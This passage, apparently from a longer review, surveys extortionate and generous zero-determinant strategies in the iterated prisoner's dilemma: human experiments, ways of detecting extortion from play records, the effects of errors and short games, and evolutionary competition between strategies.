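Students scored less than the program they played when it was extortionate, and more when it was generous. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because students cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds and with the extortionate ones in only 34.2%. The more extortionate program earned less than the milder one, as it would against an unbending player, though the 1.6-cent gap could easily be chance with groups this small.

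Money doesn't explain why students cooperated less with extortioners. Always cooperating would have earned a student about 9 cents a round more than always defecting against the extortionate program with factor 3, and about 8 cents more against the generous program with the same factor.

The refusals cost both sides money. Students who faced the harsher extortioner earned about 13 cents a round, compared with the 19 they would have earned by cooperating fully. The program lost about 18 cents a round, three times as much as the students, as required by the line it enforced. Hilbe and colleagues also estimated this ratio by comparing students who cooperated more with those who cooperated less, and got about 2.6. This is close to the ratios in experiments where people can pay to fine someone who has behaved badly.

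Many students held out against extortion to the end. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated, and fewer than 14% always did. Against the generous programs, only one student in 30 never cooperated, and more than 63% always did.

The motive is less clear. More than half of the participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions. But students also cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Extortioners defect often, so this reciprocity would produce much of the refusal even if the students didn't intend to discipline anyone. The students may also have needed more than 60 rounds to learn that cooperating raised their payoffs, although this doesn't explain why they learned faster against generous programs that were just as complex.

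Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested the effects of game length and information about the opponent. They had 256 students in China play against the two programs with factor 3, for either 60 or 500 rounds. Half of the students knew that their opponent was a fixed computer program. The others were told only that they had a fixed opponent.

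| Students' information | Rounds | Program that earned more | Cooperation with the extortioner over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent is a program | 500 | Extortionate | Rose |
| Opponent is a program | 60 | No clear difference | No clear trend |
| Not told | 500 | Generous | Fell |
| Not told | 60 | Generous | No clear trend |

The 60-round games with uninformed students replicated the German result. Over 500 rounds, uninformed students became less cooperative with the extortioner, so lack of time to learn cannot be the whole reason people refuse.

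Students who had both the information and the time partly gave in, cooperating with the extortionate program in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. That program averaged 2.94 points a round, more than the generous program's 2.26 but slightly less than the 3 points that steady mutual cooperation gives. Its average exceeded 3 only late in the game, reaching 3.13 over the last 60 rounds, compared with 3.73 against a student who always cooperated.

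Telling people that they face a program removes the hope that the opponent will relent, and it may also remove the feeling that a person is treating them unfairly. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human who used a fixed strategy. If the loss of hope is what matters, people give in for the reason Press and Dyson gave, which is that refusing can't influence an opponent whose strategy is fixed.

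The programs never changed in either experiment, so people could not have gained by refusing. The results show how willing people are to hold firm, but not whether holding firm makes an extortioner fairer. Testing that requires an X who can change strategy in response.

### People against people

Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 students with one another for 49 rounds, using the same payoffs in cents. In 15 pairs there was no prize for finishing ahead. In 18 pairs one player would receive €10 for finishing at least 10% ahead, and both players knew which one. In the other 18, either player could win the €10 this way.

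Players in pairs without the prize cooperated in 55% of rounds, compared with 35% in the other two groups. They also earned more during the game, 23 cents a round compared with 19. Of the 18 players the experimenters singled out for the prize, ten won it.

Becks and Milinski then identified players who behaved like extortioners, meaning those who had finished 10% ahead and whose partners had not earned less when the partners cooperated most. These partners often defected in protest, which reduced the extortioners' earnings below those of the generous-looking players in the pairs without a prize. Yet the extortioners did not relent. Between the first 30 rounds and the last 19, they did not become more likely to cooperate after their partner had cooperated, and those whom the experimenters had chosen for the prize mostly became less likely to. Extortion was profitable once the €10 prize was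 included.

These selection rules favor players who look like extortioners, so the analysis can't show how common extortion was. Becks and Milinski acknowledge that the behavior was not strictly extortion as Press and Dyson define it. The comparison of earnings still shows that the partners' resistance had an effect, and that an outside reward outweighed it.

The size of the prize explains why. Spread over 49 rounds, €10 is worth about 20 cents a round. If Y plays the PSO Gambler and never gives in, the fair split earns X 30 cents a round in a long game. A demand of χ = 1.2 earns X only 24 cents, but it puts X about 11% ahead, so X makes about 44 cents with the prize. Unbending strategies work against an X that wants the highest payoff from the game itself. If X gains from being ahead, Y can do better with tit-for-tat, which keeps the two payoffs equal and so prevents X from winning the prize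 if the game is long enough.

Extortion also made players less popular with their partners. Afterwards, the players rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players in the pairs without a prize received an average of 2.0, and extortioners who had been singled out for the prize received 5.1.

Y's resistance has less effect still if X can replace Y. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one person played separate 60-round games with two others at the same time. In 29 of the 46 groups, a fourth person waited, and every ten rounds the central player could swap one of the two partners for the person waiting. Whoever was waiting earned nothing.

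Of the 29 central players who had this power, 13 met the experimenters' criteria for extortion, compared with one of the 17 who lacked it. These 13 cooperated in 37% of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59%. The 13 extortioners earned 27.1 cents per game round, compared with 22.1 for the other 16 central players who had the power. Their partners earned 16.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the partners of the other 16.

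Few partners openly resisted, and the central players soon replaced most of those who did. Questionnaires suggested that many of the replaced players regretted resisting. At these payoffs, Y can always get the mutual-defection payoff from an extortioner, so by refusing Y normally loses at most the difference between that and the payoff from giving in. Here, a player who refused could lose all income for ten rounds, while X lost little because someone else was ready to cooperate. Even under these conditions, 16 of the 29 central players didn't become extortioners, and those who did earned less than the 30 cents a round that mutual cooperation pays.

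### Recognizing an extortioner

Chen and Fu name two practical obstacles to resisting extortion. People may give up too soon, as they did in some of these experiments, and they may not notice the extortion. An extortioner cooperates some of the time, and no single move reveals the extortion.

Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, developed a way to detect extortion from the record of play. At conventional payoffs, a memory-one player is an extortioner exactly when p4 = 0, p2 + p3 is less than 1, and

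p1 = [2(p2 + p3) + 1]/3.

An observer sees X's moves but not the probabilities behind them, so the method first counts how often X cooperated after each of the four outcomes. It then finds the extortionate coefficients closest to these frequencies, using the same sum of squared differences that Glynatsi and Knight used to judge best responses. This fit also gives an estimate of χ. Extortion is likely if the sum is near zero and the estimated χ is above 1.

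Both conditions matter. A player who always defects also has a sum near zero, but its estimated χ of −2.9 rules out extortion.

Estimating χ accurately takes a lot of data. Knight and colleagues give an example in which an extortioner with χ = 2, playing (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), meets a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting. Over 20 rounds, the extortioner cooperates after 2 of 2 rounds of mutual cooperation, 1 of 5 rounds in which the other player exploited it, 3 of 8 rounds in which it exploited the other player, and 0 of 4 rounds of mutual defection. The fitted χ is 1.94, which is close to the true value, but partly by luck. If the extortioner had cooperated after two of the five rounds in which it was exploited, the estimate would have been 1.5, and after three, 1.06, which is almost fair. Knight and colleagues also ran matches of 2,000 rounds, repeated 60 times, and their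 estimates for extortioners with factors of 2, 3 and 4 were accurate to within 0.01.

A Y who gives in also learns the least about X's strategy. If Y always cooperates, an extortionate X is never exploited and the two never both defect, so Y can't observe how X responds to either outcome. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with X's overall rate of cooperation, which is only a guess. A Y who sometimes defects sees how X responds to all four possible outcomes of a round.

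Knight and colleagues also applied the method to a tournament of 204 strategies. An extortioner with χ = 2 won 85% of its matches but finished 200th, with 1.82 points a round. The highest scorers cooperated with one another while exploiting weaker strategies. Knight and colleagues took this as evidence that sophisticated strategies recognize extortion and adapt to it.

A player doesn't have to recognize extortioners to resist them, however. The memory-one PSO Gambler came fourth, with 2.91 points a round, although it responds only to the last outcome and can't identify opponents. A player who uses such a strategy from the first round resists extortioners and loses nothing against players who always cooperate.

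Y needs the record mainly to decide whether to keep resisting, which depends on whether X is changing. Y could estimate χ over successive stretches of the game and see whether it falls. Each stretch would have to be much longer than 20 rounds, because an error of one move in five made a demand of 2 look like 1.5.

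## Does the result survive errors, short games and competition in a population?

The calculations so far assume that players always make the move they intend, that the game goes on forever, and that X wants only the highest average payoff. Errors preserve X's incentive to be fair but can greatly reduce the payoff from fairness. A short game weakens X's control over the split. Competition in a very small population can reverse the result.

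### Why one mistake ruins tit-for-tat

Suppose each player makes the opposite of its intended move with a small probability ε in every round. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round while the first cooperates again. They take turns exploiting each other until the next mistake, which either restores cooperation or starts a run of mutual defection. In the long run they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes, and each averages 2.25 at conventional payoffs. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who cooperate at random half the time do equally well. Rarer mistakes don't raise this average, because only another mistake can end the retaliation.

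Two PSO Gamblers can recover from an accidental defection without a second mistake. The player who defected keeps defecting, because a Gambler never cooperates right after exploiting its co-player. The other cooperates for about two rounds on average and then defects too. From mutual defection, each cooperates with probability 0.121, and mutual cooperation resumes once both do so in the same round. Chen and Fu report that errors lower the share of mutual cooperation only by an amount of order ε, as they do for win-stay lose-shift. As mistakes become rarer, this share therefore approaches 100% for the Gamblers, while it stays at 25% for tit-for-tat.

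A loss of order ε can still be large. Both Gamblers cooperate after mutual defection only once in 69 tries, so a single mistake keeps them out of mutual cooperation for an average of 101 rounds. Either player can make the mistake, so for small ε the loss is about 203ε. The table compares pairs of identical players at conventional payoffs.

| Both players use | Rounds lost per mistake | Mutual cooperation, ε = 0.1% | Mutual cooperation, ε = 1% | Each earns, ε = 1% |
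|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Until another mistake | 25% | 25% | 2.25 |
| PSO Gambler | 101 | 84% | 39% | 2.09 |
| Generous ZD player, κ = 2 | 8 | 98% | 87% | 2.93 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 | 99.6% | 96% | 2.95 |

With one mistake in every hundred moves, two Gamblers do worse than two tit-for-tat players because of the same low q4 that makes the Gambler unbending. A class A player must be slow to cooperate after mutual defection, or its opponent gains by extorting it. At conventional payoffs, even the quickest class A strategy loses about 38 rounds per mistake. The generous ZD player is also unbending, but it forgives right after the other player defects, before both players are defecting. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* similarly says that forgiveness in generous versions of tit-for-tat prevents cascades of retaliation.

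### X has to repair cooperation

Errors also change X's best reply to the Gambler. Without errors, X could do no better than cooperate in every round. But if the Gambler defects by accident while X cooperates, it goes on defecting for as long as X cooperates. At an error rate of 1%, X earns 1.31 a round by always cooperating, less than the 1.83 it would earn by always defecting. The Gambler earns 4.10 a round against an always-cooperating X.

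Tit-for-tat does much better, with 2.65 for X and 2.62 for the Gambler. X defects in return, which leads to mutual defection. The Gambler then sometimes cooperates, and X cooperates in response. For small ε, the two players need about 20 rounds to recover from the Gambler's mistake and about 10 from X's.

Tit-for-tat is the extortioner with χ = 1 and the largest φ. With the largest φ at each χ and the same 1% error rate, X earns 2.65 at χ = 1, 1.99 at χ = 2 and 1.92 at χ = 3. Errors reduce the payoff from a fair split below 3, but X still earns less by demanding more, so the incentive to be fair survives.

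### What errors do to payoff control

A player who misfires with probability ε behaves like one who replaces its strategy with a coin toss in a fraction 2ε of rounds. Adding this to the count of X's switches between cooperation and defection changes the extortioner's line to

(s_X − P) − χ(s_Y − P) = ε(2C − 1) / [(1 − 2ε)φ],

where C is the share of rounds in which X cooperates. The right-hand side was zero without errors. Now it depends on C, and therefore on what Y does, so X no longer controls the relation exactly. For the extortioner with χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, an error rate of 1% can shift the relation by up to 0.27 points. Against a Y that always defects, this X cooperates by accident now and then, earning 0.98 while Y earns 1.08. The extortioner has lost its guarantee of never finishing behind.

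If X knows its error rate, it can adjust its intended probabilities, but its actual probability of cooperating always lies between ε and 1 − ε. An extortioner needs p4 = 0 and a generous ZD player needs p1 = 1, so neither can enforce its line exactly. With 1% errors at conventional payoffs, the lowest baseline X can enforce at χ = 2 is 1.09 instead of 1. Equal payoffs require both p1 = 1 and p4 = 0, so X cannot enforce them either, and the smallest χ it can enforce is about 1.05.

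*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (2021) covers misreading the other player's move, which has a similar effect. If X sometimes mistakes mutual defection for having exploited Y, it will sometimes cooperate afterwards, which again raises its baseline above P.

Chen and Fu attribute this kind of drift to a "trembling hand" or a "blurred" mind. It barely changes classes A and D, and in games with T + S < 2P the boundary of class A doesn't move at all. They also found non-ZD strategies that hold both players' payoffs to exactly O, provided Y knows X's baseline O.

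### Games that may end after any round

Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability w, so that it lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund worked out ZD strategies for such games in *Partners or rivals?*. The opening move now counts, because its effect no longer vanishes in an infinite average. Let p0 be X's probability of cooperating in the first round. In the general ZD formulas, the quantity

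w·p_i + (1 − w)·p0

takes the place of each p_i. An extortioner needs this quantity to be zero after mutual defection, so both p4 and p0 must be zero, and it has to open by defecting. A generous ZD player needs it to be 1 after mutual cooperation, so it has to open by cooperating. In the terms of *Partners or rivals?*, the first player is "cautious", meaning never the first to cooperate, and the second is "nice", meaning never the first to defect.

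A short game also rules out small demands. An extortioner's p1 = [1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − P)]/w is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The shorter the game, the larger φ(χ − 1) has to be, and because φ has an upper limit, χ has a lower limit. At conventional payoffs, the formula from Dimou and McAvoy gives w ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

| χ | Smallest continuation probability | Average length of that game |
|---|---|---|
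| 10 | 0.56 | 2.3 rounds |
| 3 | 0.69 | 3.3 rounds |
| 2 | 0.78 | 4.5 rounds |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 7 rounds |
| 1.1 | 0.96 | 27 rounds |
| 1.01 | 0.996 | 252 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | Infinite |

X needs a longer game to enforce a modest demand than a large one, and because this game is symmetric, X can enforce equal payoffs only if the game never ends. A longer memory doesn't reduce the game length X needs. Dimou and McAvoy also proved that any payoff relation X can enforce in a short game remains enforceable in a longer one.

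*Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2017) gives the threshold continuation probability for equalizers as the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S), which is 1/2 at conventional payoffs. In a game that may end, an equalizer's opening move affects the payoff it sets for Y. The paper also proves that the only memory-one strategies that force a linear relation between the players' payoffs are ZD strategies and those that cooperate with the same probability in every round.

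### How much control X loses

The threshold at χ = 1 concerns exact equality, and the actual inequality can be small. Ueda's bound also applies to a game of fixed length. Over N rounds, X's expected total departure from its line is

[X's chance of cooperating in round N + 1 − its chance in round 1] / φ.

Tit-for-tat has φ = 1/5, so its expected total score differs from its co-player's by at most 5 points, however long the game is. Over 200 rounds, that is at most 0.025 points a round, so tit-for-tat nearly equalizes payoffs in any game of reasonable length.

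The formula also shows that an extortioner that opens by defecting can depart from its line only in its own favor, while one that opens by cooperating can depart only in Y's favor. Over 60 rounds, the extortioner with χ = 3 and φ = 1/26 can depart from its line by up to 0.43 points a round, and doubling φ halves this limit. Ueda concludes that ZD strategies with a smaller bound on this departure are more powerful, but leaves open how to find them in general.

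### The slow road to mutual cooperation

φ has no effect on an extortioner's long-run payoff against an unbending player, but it has a large effect on how soon the two start to cooperate. Suppose X has a χ just above 1 and opens by defecting, as exact control requires, while the Gambler opens by cooperating. With the largest φ, they need an average of 10 rounds to reach mutual cooperation. X earns about 17 points in that time, compared with 31 if both had cooperated from the start. With φ a tenth as large, X changes its move so rarely that they need 104 rounds.

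With χ close to 1, a short game may therefore end before the average payoff approaches its long-run value of nearly 3. The same opening defection does even worse against tit-for-tat, because the players then take turns exploiting each other and never cooperate in the same round. X can avoid the delay by opening with cooperation. It then loses exact control over the split, but it wanted a nearly equal split anyway.

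X's best reply to the Gambler is still to cooperate from the first round if w is at least 0.74, which means an average game of 3.8 rounds. In shorter games, X does better by always defecting, because the Gambler has too few rounds to punish defection.

If both players choose freely and know which round is last, each will defect in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, as Hilbe and colleagues note in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*. A fixed Y doesn't adjust its strategy in this way, so most of the cooperation survives. Against the Gambler, an X that knows the length of the game does best to cooperate until the last two rounds and then defect in both. This earns 8.09 points over those two rounds, compared with 8 for defecting only in the last one. Over the last three rounds,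 defecting every time would earn 10.41, less than the 11.09 from cooperating once and then defecting twice.

### Selection compares one player with another

In a population, strategies spread by doing better than their rivals, so a high payoff helps only if other players' payoffs are lower. Suppose a population of N players contains PSO Gamblers and extortioners with χ = 2, and everyone plays everyone else. Two Gamblers earn 3 each and two extortioners earn 1 each. When the two types meet, the Gambler earns 1.5 and the extortioner earns 2. Chen and Fu apply a general condition under which selection favors the Gambler:

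(N − 2)·3 + N·1.5 > N·2 + (N − 2)·1.

This simplifies to N > 8/3. In a population of two with one player of each type, the only match is between them, and the extortioner wins it. With a third player, some matches are between players of the same type, and in those matches Gamblers earn three times as much as extortioners. The condition holds for any strength of selection and any mutation rate.

The table gives the smallest population in which selection favors each strategy over an extortioner, calculated from the same condition. Comparing these sizes shows how much the Gambler's resistance adds.

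| Extortioner's χ | PSO Gambler | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 23 |
| 10 | 4 | None |

A larger demand helps the extortioner against players who always cooperate, and selection favors the extortioner in a population of any size once χ reaches 3.5. No demand gives the extortioner an advantage against Gamblers in a population of four or more.

Chen and Fu also simulated a population of 100 with several strategies, including the PSO Gambler, a generous ZD player with κ = 2, tit-for-tat and an extortioner. They used the Moran process, in which players with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce and each offspring replaces another member. Mutations were so rare that at most two strategies were present at once. The three unbending or nearly unbending strategies were more common than average at every strength of selection they tried, and under strong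 selection the extortioners almost disappeared.

### Neighbors on a grid

Players who interact only with their neighbors meet others with the same strategy more often, which should hurt extortioners. Chen and colleagues placed 100 players on a 10 × 10 grid with opposite edges joined, so that everyone had four neighbors. Each player always cooperated, extorted, or played the PSO Gambler. When a player died, its neighbors competed for the empty place, and those with higher payoffs had a small advantage. Occasionally, a mutation introduced one of the three strategies at random.

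At χ = 1 the extortioner is tit-for-tat, all three strategies earn 3 against one another, and each held about a third of the grid. At χ = 4 the Gambler was the most common, always cooperate came second, and extortioners fell below a third. The formulas that Chen and colleagues derived for weak selection and rare mutations match their simulations closely and give these long-run shares:

| χ | Always cooperate | Extortioner | PSO Gambler | Extortioner's share without Gamblers |
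|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Just above 1 | 40% | 21% | 40% | 34% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% | 39% | 44% |
| No limit | 33% | 28% | 39% | 50% |

Gamblers keep extortioners below a third of the population at every χ above 1. Within that range, though, extortioners become more common as χ rises, because they take more from players who always cooperate, even though they earn less against Gamblers. So an unbending strategy can make a single X want a fair split without making milder extortioners more successful than greedier ones in a mixed population.

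Chen and colleagues warn that under stronger selection, two strategies can coexist for so long that their method fails, since it assumes one replaces the other before the next mutation. They expect this for both pairings that include an extortioner. They are right about the pairing with always cooperate, where a lone player of either strategy earns more than the rest of the population. But a lone extortioner among Gamblers earns less than the 3 points that the Gamblers earn with one another, so selection does not favor it.

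These studies also use payoffs from games without errors, in which Gamblers and players who always cooperate do equally well, so either can replace the other by chance. This matters because extortioners depend on exploiting players who always cooperate. With 1% errors, a Gambler earns 4.10 against a player who always cooperates, while two players who always cooperate earn 2.99 each. Selection would then remove the players who always cooperate, although the Gamblers who replaced them would earn only 2.09 with one another.

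### Why extortion fades in large populations

Results from before the discovery of unbending strategies support the same conclusion. Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, showed that extortioners are not evolutionarily stable at any finite χ. Two extortioners hold each other to P, and some other strategy always does better than that against an extortioner.

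Their clearest example uses an equalizer that holds every co-player to 2. It beats win-stay lose-shift in every match, earning about 2.45. Yet win-stay lose-shift drove it to extinction from every starting mixture they tried, because two win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 each while two equalizers earn 2 each. Populations that started with this equalizer also evolved away from ZD strategies by mutation in simulations with 1,024 players.

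If ZD players carry a tag that lets them recognize and cooperate with one another, and use their controlling strategy only on outsiders, the same equalizer can displace players who always defect, provided that it starts with more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived because opponents would evolve to counteract the recognition.

In their study of the evolution of extortion, Hilbe and colleagues found that extortioners did well only in very small populations. With their parameters, the advantage disappeared above ten players. Win-stay lose-shift loses every match to an extortioner in the donation game but still outperforms extortioners in any population larger than 1 + χ. Extortioners could nevertheless help cooperation to start. They do as well as players who always defect, so they can spread among them by chance, and once defectors are rare,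 win-stay lose-shift can take over. Without extortioners, a population could remain stuck in defection for a long time.

Generous ZD players do better than either. Stewart and Plotkin proved that in any population of more than two, some generous ZD strategy can replace any ZD strategy whose baseline is below R. A generous player can itself be too generous, however. Under weak selection, no strategy can displace it by selection as long as

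κ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

The generous player loses κ points relative to R for every point a defecting newcomer loses, and if κ is too large the newcomer does better in relative terms. The limit on κ is 1.25 in a population of three, 1.97 in a population of 100, and approaches 2 as N grows. The κ = 2 player in Chen and Fu's simulation is just above this limit. In simulations where any memory-one strategy could appear, the population spent over 100 times longer near these robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

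Extortion is more likely to succeed when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never meet one another. Hilbe and colleagues modeled hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When both evolved at a similar speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they adapted to their hosts by cooperating, and the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. The slower-evolving hosts gained for the same reason that a fixed player gains against a learner, and they kept their gains only because they didn't switch to outright defection once the symbionts cooperated.

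### When being ahead matters more

In the extreme case of a population of two, a player cares only about the gap between the two scores. Against the Gambler, the extortioner's lead grows from 0 at χ = 1 to 0.50 at χ = 2 and approaches 0.82 as χ grows without bound, so an X that wants only to win should demand as much as possible. When Becks and Milinski offered bonuses for finishing ahead, people also kept extorting despite their partners' resistance.

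An X that cares about both its payoff and its lead still chooses the fair split unless it values each point of lead at more than 1.4 points of its own payoff. Making the largest demand lowers X's payoff by 1.18 points a round and gives it a lead of 0.82 points.

Y can remove the temptation by making it impossible for X to get ahead. Tit-for-tat nearly does this, since it never falls more than 5 points behind, but it copes badly with errors. Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to search for "friendly rivals", strategies that sustain full cooperation with one another and never fall behind any opponent. They found that a tiny fraction of the deterministic strategies that remember three rounds qualify. One of them, CAPRI, is simple enough to describe in words. Friendly rivals resist replacement in a population of any size, including two, and at any ratio of benefit to cost. At conventional payoffs,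 an extortioner can neither get ahead of a friendly rival nor fall behind it, so it earns P at every χ above 1. As with tit-for-tat, X gains nothing by demanding slightly less and has to give up extortion altogether to earn more.
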